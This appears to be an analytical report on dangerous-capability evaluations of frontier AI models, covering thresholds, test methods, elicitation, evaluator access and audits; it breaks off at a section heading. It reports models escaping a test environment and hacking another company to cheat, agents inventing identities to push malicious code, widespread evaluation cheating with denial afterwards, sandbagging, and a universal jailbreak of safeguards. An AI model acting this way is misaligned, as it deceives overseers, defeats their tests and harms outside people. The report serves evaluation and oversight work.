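# Dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models: who gets access, who sees the results and what the public learns

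## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and who takes part

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether, and how well, an AI model can do something that could contribute to large-scale harm. These tests commonly cover help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and the automation of AI research. Companies, government institutes and independent organisations run them on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Testing typically takes place during training, before release and afterwards. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

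Such tests are needed because a model acquires its abilities in training, and some of them surprise its developers. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argued that a developer could unintentionally produce a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design. They focused on frontier models because more capable models can do more tasks, including harmful ones, and because researchers understand new models less well than old ones. They used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the political order.

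Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to escape its environment, obtain money and computing power, and run copies of itself. Developers have since settled on a shorter core list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common concerns.

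Many of these skills have ordinary uses, so a strong performance does not show that a capability is dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that definition, whether a capability is dangerous depends on who is using the model. A model may explain uranium enrichment to a student, but the student is still far from having a weapon because the model cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. The same explanation could help a state with a civilian nuclear industry more, since such a state may lack little except the expertise.

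### How they differ from other tests

A general benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models by score. A dangerous-capability evaluation uses scores only to judge how much a model adds to the harm a particular person or group could already do with, say, a search engine. Benchmarks can still supply part of the evidence. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers who first compare a new model with one they have already judged safe enough to release. They may stop there if the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, but they need slower and more expensive tests if it does better.

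Other evaluations test safeguards, which are steps that reduce the harm a capability can do, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or limiting who may use it. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still know a great deal about them. To find out, evaluators use prompts, tools and extra training to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They often test a version that has no safeguards yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of evaluation explains that this gives an estimate of the most the model could do, and that a separate round of testing then shows how much of that ability the safeguards block. Developers need both results because someone who steals the model may be able to remove its safeguards.

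Evaluations also differ in whether they test what a model can do or what it would do. Researchers use alignment evaluations to test for an inclination to deceive, resist shutdown or pursue goals that nobody gave the model. A model without such inclinations can still be dangerous if it obediently helps a malicious user. An incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 involved both ability and inclination. According to the company's preliminary account, as CSIS relates it, models in an internal hacking evaluation found a way out of their isolated test environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skill, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

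Evaluators have made more progress in measuring what models can do than what they tend to do, because completing a task shows that a model is capable of it. Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of a model's tendencies. As Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere. As a precaution in the meantime, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

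### Thresholds, and one result followed to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said that further measures apply. If tests show that a model has reached that level, the developer must respond in a stated way, for instance with stronger security, tighter filters or a halt to the release. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. The company does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development.

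In an invented example, a company is preparing to release a model. The model will meet the biology threshold in the company's published policy if it makes science graduates at least twice as likely to succeed at a sensitive laboratory task. If it does, the company will not release it without filters that outside testers have tried to defeat. The model beats its predecessor on standard biology questions, so comparing the two is not enough to show that it falls below the threshold. The company then recruits 80 graduates and gives them a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one. Forty of them can use the internet, and the other forty can also use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Eight people succeed in the first group and 22 in the second.

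The difference between the groups is the human uplift, or how much better people do with the model than without it. Here the success rate rises from 20% to 55%, well above the threshold of doubling. The safety staff write up the trial, and an outside evaluator checks the method. An internal committee recommends holding the release, and the chief executive agrees. Engineers build the filter, testers find a way round it, the engineers repair it, and the model comes out three weeks late. The rule alone determined very little of this, because people had to judge whether the harmless task was a fair stand-in, whether doubling was the right threshold, and when the filter was good enough.

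Real results are often less clear. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this, but it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It cited both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face incident as reasons, so the threshold alone does not explain the training pause.

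Such policies may not bind a company firmly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Still, outsiders often cannot tell from a company's policy what it will do when a model crosses a capability threshold.

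### The parties

Developers hold the models and decide on release. Nobody else can fully replace their testing, because their staff know how they built the model and can access parts of it that outsiders usually cannot. But developers have a commercial interest in the outcome, which is the main argument for bringing in outside testers.

Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are outside organisations that test a developer's models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, 2024) that its basic mission is to have the world "not be taken by surprise" by dangerous AI.

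Governments also have their own testers. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It can draw on national-security expertise that private evaluators lack. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute said the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its predecessor, US AISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in October 2024 and described the tests in a public technical report (US AISI, 2024).

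Regulators take part where the law refers to the companies' policies. California requires large developers to publish their policies, including how they define and assess thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that violates its own policy can be fined up to $1 million, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice under the AI Act give their policies to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI responded to both regimes in May 2026 with a separate document, which it said explains how its practices align with the new requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

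Selected partners are companies or agencies that receive a model, or findings about it, from its developer while the general public has neither. If a model is good at hacking, the partners might be firms that defend widely used software. Everyone else depends on what the other parties publish, above all the system card, which is the report, including safety test results, that a developer issues with a model.

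### Early history

The first tests of this kind on frontier models took place in the months around GPT-4's release in March 2023. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could gain resources and evade human oversight. Barnes reported that the models could not carry out the dangerous activities but could do several of the component tasks, such as getting people to do things for them. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* set out a larger scheme in which the results of such tests would guide training, release, security and reporting. In December the team became an independent nonprofit, METR.

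Google DeepMind was building its own tests. The *Gemini* (2023) technical report said the company's models solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those requiring longer exploration and planning. By 2024 the company had a suite covering cybersecurity, persuasion, self-proliferation and a model's reasoning about its own situation. Presenting it in the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong said the company had committed to tests that would give warning some time before a capability became critical. She conceded that the existing tests were not yet hard enough to justify radical action.

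Companies developed written policies alongside the tests. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended the same approach that year, which is to set thresholds beforehand, commit to specific measures at each and be ready to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had policies by the time of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to produce one. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. Companies keep revising them, and Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy in February 2026.

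From the beginning, evaluators had to decide how much to publish. ARC Evals explained in *Managing risks of our own work* that it had published a report on its tests to increase understanding of what frontier models could do. It also acknowledged the objection that such research makes dangerous capabilities easier to develop. Its published description of the GPT-4 and Claude work left out transcripts and details of the software agents it had tested, according to a note in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Shevlane and colleagues wanted some tests to be simple enough for people with little technical training to follow, because this would help create common knowledge of the risks, meaning that people know of a danger and know that others do too. But they also warned that a published result could encourage new weapons programmes or lead a competitor to rush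 its own release.

The company in the invented case faces that choice with its 22 successes against eight. It can give the figures only to its outside evaluator, UK AISI and CAISI, which is expert-only evaluation, or it can print them in the system card, which is public disclosure. The engineers who repair the filter work from the same numbers either way. But legislators, rival companies, customers and would-be attackers learn the result only if the company publishes it, and only then can each of them expect the others to have seen it. This report examines evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether that makes safety measures more likely, and what its drawbacks are.

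## What the tests measure and what a score shows

A reader would learn little from the invented company's 22 successes against eight without knowing what the graduates had to do, how long they had and which version of the model they used. The same is true of real results. Evaluators cannot build a weapon or attack a working hospital to find out what a model can do, so every test is a substitute, and some are much more realistic than others.

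### Biological and chemical weapons

The cheapest biology tests to run are sets of written questions. An evaluator might ask why an experiment with a virus failed, mark the model's answer against a key, and compare the model's score with specialists' scores on the same questions. Models overtook the specialists on some of these sets in early 2025. METR (2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from the virologists' own specialties. UK AISI similarly found that, in chemistry and biology together, models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting laboratory work.

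These scores measure what a model knows. Someone who wants to make a pathogen also has to get that knowledge out of the model and act on it, which is why evaluators run human-uplift trials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran one entirely on computers (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). They gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four task sets that had expert scores, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have.

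Laboratory work is a harder test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but not use AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to learn to use a pipette, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no procedures, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged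 the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but even that fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through a procedure before they failed. They had the most trouble with DNA assembly, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

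Nine completions are too few to show that AI does not help novices in the laboratory. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The invented company's threshold, a doubling, lies inside both ranges, so a trial of this size would not have settled whether a model had crossed it. A fourfold effect like the one Zhang and colleagues measured on screen looks unlikely for this work, these novices and these models. But developers have since replaced the models of mid-2025 several times, and the trial was not designed to measure how much a trained virologist would gain.

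### Cyberattack

Hacking is easier to test realistically because an evaluator can build a network in software, let the model attack it and see whether it gets in. UK AISI uses two formats. In a capture-the-flag task, the model passes if it finds a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in a system. UK AISI rates the difficulty of these tasks by how much experience a human would need, from less than a year for an apprentice to ten years or more for an expert. The other format, a cyber range, is a whole simulated network in which the model has to link many steps together.

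Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives its results in both formats. No model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, over an average of five runs and with up to 50 million tokens per run. (A token is a short piece of text, and the number of tokens is a rough measure of how much computing the model may use.)

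The main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps across the ten, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These figures imply an average of about 18 steps in the seven incomplete attempts, so Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came mostly from the three it completed.

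Ten attempts are not many. A model whose true success rate was 20% or 50% could easily succeed three times in ten. One standard way to find the range of true rates that fit such a small sample is the Wilson interval. For a success rate p in n attempts, and with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Three successes in ten give (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. A later version of the model, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, completed the same range in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. That gives (0.792 ± 0.359)/1.384, or about 31% to 83%. The two intervals overlap a good deal, and if both versions were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would turn up 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. A second range,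 "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier version never completed it, and the later one did so in three of ten attempts.

Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps without human help, so a reader can be confident that it is able to, but much less confident about how often it would. Even the low end of the range may be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. With an 11% chance each time, ten independent attempts would give about a two-in-three chance of at least one success.

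On a real network, though, nine failed attempts might alert somebody. UK AISI's test ranges had no active defenders and lacked security tools that companies often have, and UK AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The Decoder reports that in a separate test by the security firm XBOW, Mythos Preview was excellent at finding flaws in code but only fair or mediocre at some tasks that called for judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run.

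### Automated AI research

A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up the development of its own successors, leaving evaluators and policymakers less time to respond. METR tracks progress towards this with a measure called the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. Then they fit a curve to each model's successes and failures to predict its chance of success from the human time. If t is that time, the curve has the form

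chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily work for eight hours. It has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long. Its reliable range is shorter: if b were 1, it would have an 80% chance only on tasks of two hours or less.

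In METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, their update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

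The human times are the least reliable part of this measurement. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the version of the task set it introduced in January 2026, and it used estimates for the other 26. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

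Doubling the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

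Research also includes a lot of work that no program can mark, so METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, as Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can do the engineering part of AI research, but much weaker evidence that it can choose what to work on.

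### Autonomous and deceptive action

Tests of autonomy measure whether a model could keep operating without supervision. The scoring is similar to that of the research tests, based on whether the model completes tasks that take people a known amount of time. UK AISI found that the share of hour-long software tasks models completed rose from under 5% in late 2023 to more than 40%. Deception has no comparable scale. Evaluators usually read the record of what a model did and judge whether it misled someone or went beyond its task. This gives a count of incidents, seldom with results from people who did the same task for comparison.

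Some of the most serious evidence of this kind emerged incidentally in July 2026, when UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all, with access to the open internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents (models working through a task step by step with tools) took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

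Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, so the incident shows that a current model can start and sustain a deception while pursuing an ordinary goal. The figure of ten in 122 does not give a reliable rate, however, because the runs were not independent. One agent carried out most of the actions in a continuous effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left. In some runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. UK AISI also could not be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

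### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task in a fair test can do the task, but a failure may mean either that it can't or that it needed a better tool, clearer instructions or more time. Evaluators therefore treat capability scores as lower bounds and put much of their work into elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's best performance.

A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness periodically condensed the model's earlier work into a shorter record, so that it did not lose track of what it had learned. An evaluator whose harness lacked that feature would have recorded a lower score for the same model.

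A score also depends on the computing budget. In UK AISI's range tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and models were still improving at the highest budget tried. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as performance under a particular harness and budget, because a determined attacker may spend more. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. A model that succeeds one time in 20 may still be useful to an attacker if each attempt is cheap.

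The right test setup depends on what evaluators want to learn. To compare two models fairly, they may give both the same harness, as METR does for its time horizons, even if one model would do better with a different one. To find out how dangerous a model could be, they should use whatever a capable user would. The same model can therefore have two valid scores, and a reader who does not know which kind of test produced a number may mistake a fair comparison for an estimate of the most the model can do.

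A test can also be too easy. By the time of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the strongest models had completed so many of UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks that the tasks could no longer measure how far ahead they were. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that cyber capability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder, the two new models substantially exceeded even that faster trend, but the institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. It began building harder cyber ranges with active defences.

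A success sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A success rate is not a lower bound in the same way, because it can be too high by luck. Mythos Preview's true rate on the 32-step range, for example, may be below 30%. The lower bound also doesn't carry over from the test to the outside world, where a model that succeeds against an undefended network may fail against a defended one. Finally, the bound holds only if the success was genuine, which evaluators can no longer take for granted.

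### Cheating

In July 2026, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of how often models try to pass its cyber tests by illegitimate means. The paper defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. This excludes hacking the target system, which is the purpose of the tests, but includes searching the internet for the solution, attacking a machine that is not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

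The institute used another AI model to flag such attempts in the record of each run. It checked this monitor against cheating that its staff had identified by hand, and warned that the monitor probably still missed some attempts. Every model tried to cheat in some of its runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, so the institute suspected that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

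When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often left it out. In one test that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to break into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed.

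Attempts to cheat do not distort a score if the evaluator catches them. UK AISI reviews its records by hand before publishing and believes that no model has cheated undetected in its published capability results, though it cannot guarantee this. The correction can be large. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours when METR disallowed successes that came from exploiting the test. Cheating also significantly affected METR's later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking takes time, which evaluators may not have if a developer is about to release the model.

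In a hacking test, cheating is sometimes evidence of the ability being tested. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat, for example, demonstrated hacking skill even though their score was invalid. An evaluator who records such a run only as a failure corrects the score but leaves out the more important finding.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A model may refuse a task it is able to do, so OpenAI wants evaluators to report how many of their results were affected by refusals. Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing models without safeguards. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues had no safety classifiers. In the tests that led to the July incident, UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, which developers allow it to do.

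Testing a model without its safeguards measures what it can do, but members of the public will use it with the safeguards on. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks without safeguards. With them, it completes two when testers ask directly and 45 when skilled testers try to get round them. A reader who saw only the score of two would think the model harmless, and one who saw only the 60 would not know whether the safeguards had any effect. The score of 45 matters most for release to the public because it shows that the safeguards stop casual users but not determined ones. The 60 matters if someone steals the model and removes its protections, or if the developer's own staff use a version without them.

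Safeguard tests depend on elicitation just as capability tests do. When UK AISI tested the protections on GPT-5.5, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that got prohibited hacking help for every kind of malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's coding tool to build a harness that applied the method automatically throughout long tasks. Testers who had only typed in a few malicious requests and counted the refusals would have reported that the safeguards worked. OpenAI concluded that a claim that safeguards will stop experts should be tested by experts with the tools and budget that real attackers would have.

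### From a low score to "not dangerous"

Developers most often need test results to support a negative claim, that a model is not dangerous enough to require further measures. The argument from a low score to that claim needs at least five premises:

1. The model scored low because the tasks were beyond it.
2. Nobody else could get much more out of it with better tools, extra training or a larger budget.
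3. The tasks stand in for the obstacles that now prevent people from causing the harm.
4. The people in the test resemble the people who might misuse the model.
5. The model in use will be no more capable than the one in the test.

The first can fail for ordinary reasons. The evaluator may have set an impossible task by mistake, as UK AISI did, or the model may have refused. The evaluator may also have run too few attempts. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 28%, by the same formula that gives 11% to 60% for three successes in ten. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than they can.

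UK AISI's results cast doubt on the second premise whenever performance is still rising at the highest budget tried. An evaluator can support the premise by showing that more computing and several different harnesses no longer improve performance. Even then, someone may later invent a better method, and a developer cannot recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) have been published or stolen.

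The third premise can fail, as it did in "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier Mythos Preview failed the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part and never reached the equipment, so the result doesn't show how well it can attack industrial systems. The premise can fail in biology too. If a group already has someone who can grow cells, a model that fails a test of growing cells may still supply the skill the group lacks.

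The laboratory trial's use of novices bears on the fourth. A null result for undergraduates is reassuring about them, but it may not hold for people with more training. Trained people might gain more from the same model because they ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer, or they might gain less because they already know most of what it can tell them. A small chance of success for each person is also less reassuring if very many people have access to the model.

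The fifth premise can stop being true within weeks or months of a test, because the developer may train the model further, connect it to new tools or give partners a later version. For example, one version of Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", but a later version with the same name could.

Low scores are still fairly strong evidence when a model does worse than a predecessor already in wide use, on many different tasks and after serious elicitation, because people have had time to discover what the predecessor can do. The premises also help to limit a claim to what the evidence supports. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the claim that the models of mid-2025 did not greatly raise novices' chances of completing one demanding laboratory workflow in eight weeks. Showing that AI does not help people make biological weapons would take several more trials, including some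 with experts and some with newer models.

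## How much access evaluators get and what they may publish

An outside evaluator can check several of those premises only with the developer's help. For example, it needs a version of the model that does not refuse requests and enough time to try more than one harness. The developer decides whether to provide both, and its contract with the evaluator usually also governs how much of the results the evaluator may publish.

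### Access to the model, information about it, and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts, the first of which is access to the model itself. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). With grey-box access, they can also train the model further on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. White-box access lets them see the model's activations (the numbers it computes while working) and gradients (how its output would change if its weights changed). Deeper access also reveals more about the model's design, parts of which evaluators can work out from token probabilities.

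The second part is information about the training data, the company's own test results and safeguards, and how it deploys the model. A company can share very little of this. For one evaluation, OpenAI only assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. A company could instead hand over full reports and transcripts, which would let the evaluator look for mistakes in the company's methods.

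The third part is time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have but can seldom build new ones or find out why a test failed.

Giving evaluators a lot of one part of access doesn't make up for giving them too little of another. A team with four days cannot read a thousand pages of internal results, and a complete description of the training data will not reveal a hidden trigger that only white-box methods are likely to find. Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the previous level.

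| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers, chain of thought, versions from during training, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control of sampling, filter responses | Activations and gradients, training towards any objective, full access to the filters |
| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal results, design and performance of safeguards | Methods behind the internal results, settings for tools and sampling | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
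| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |

Suppose the invented company removes most virology papers from its next model's training data and announces that the model knows little virology. An evaluator has 100 multiple-choice questions about growing viruses, with four options each, so guessing would yield about 25 correct answers. With AL1 access, the evaluator tests the version that does not refuse, with the filters off, and the model answers 31 correctly. Judging by its chain of thought, the model appears to have tried its best. The evaluator can report that the model did little better than guessing with the prompts it tried, but it can't tell from this test what someone with stolen weights and a collection of virology papers could achieve.

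With AL2 access, the evaluator trains the model on published virology papers, and the score rises to 68. It has now established that removing the papers made the knowledge harder to get at but did not put it out of reach. It can also measure more efficiently. If the model picks the right answer to a question 30% of the time, estimating that rate by asking repeatedly, with a standard error of five percentage points, takes

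0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² = 84 attempts.

An evaluator who can see token probabilities can tell from one run how likely the model is to give a particular answer, if the model answers directly. This does not help on long tasks with many steps.

If the score had stayed at 31 after the extra training, an evaluator with AL2 access could not have told whether the model was unable to learn virology or was deliberately answering badly. With AL3 access, the evaluator could search the activations for signs that the model recognises the right answer while giving a wrong one. It could also check whether the company removed the papers, and compare its results with the company's transcripts. Finding no sign of deliberate failure would not rule it out. Charnock and colleagues note that such methods have worked best on models with public weights, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried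 them on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum that the EU code allows and AL2 the current state of the art. Actual access has often been poorer, as the week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought, a guide to OpenAI's harness and answers to a questionnaire. This model access was close to AL1, which also includes versions from during training. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could offer AL2 now, because an evaluator can do most of this work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. But they had only public information about what companies provide, so some private arrangements may have given evaluators more access than they knew.

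### Assurance about a company

An evaluator with AL3 access to one model might still not know that the company was using a stronger one internally, or that managers had ignored the evaluator's last report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence a reader can have in an auditor's conclusions.

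Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At AAL-3 they assume even less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

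Access Levels measure what an evaluator receives, and Assurance Levels measure how far others can rely on its conclusions, so the numbers on the two scales don't correspond. An evaluator with every white-box tool would still provide weak assurance if it had only the company's word that the model it tested was the one in use.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the wider scope matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that only the company's own staff use, and may depend on whether the company monitors those models. METR had already tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access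 to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour. These organisations would gain work if companies adopted the proposal, and they also know from experience what companies refuse to show them.

### Two sets of secrets

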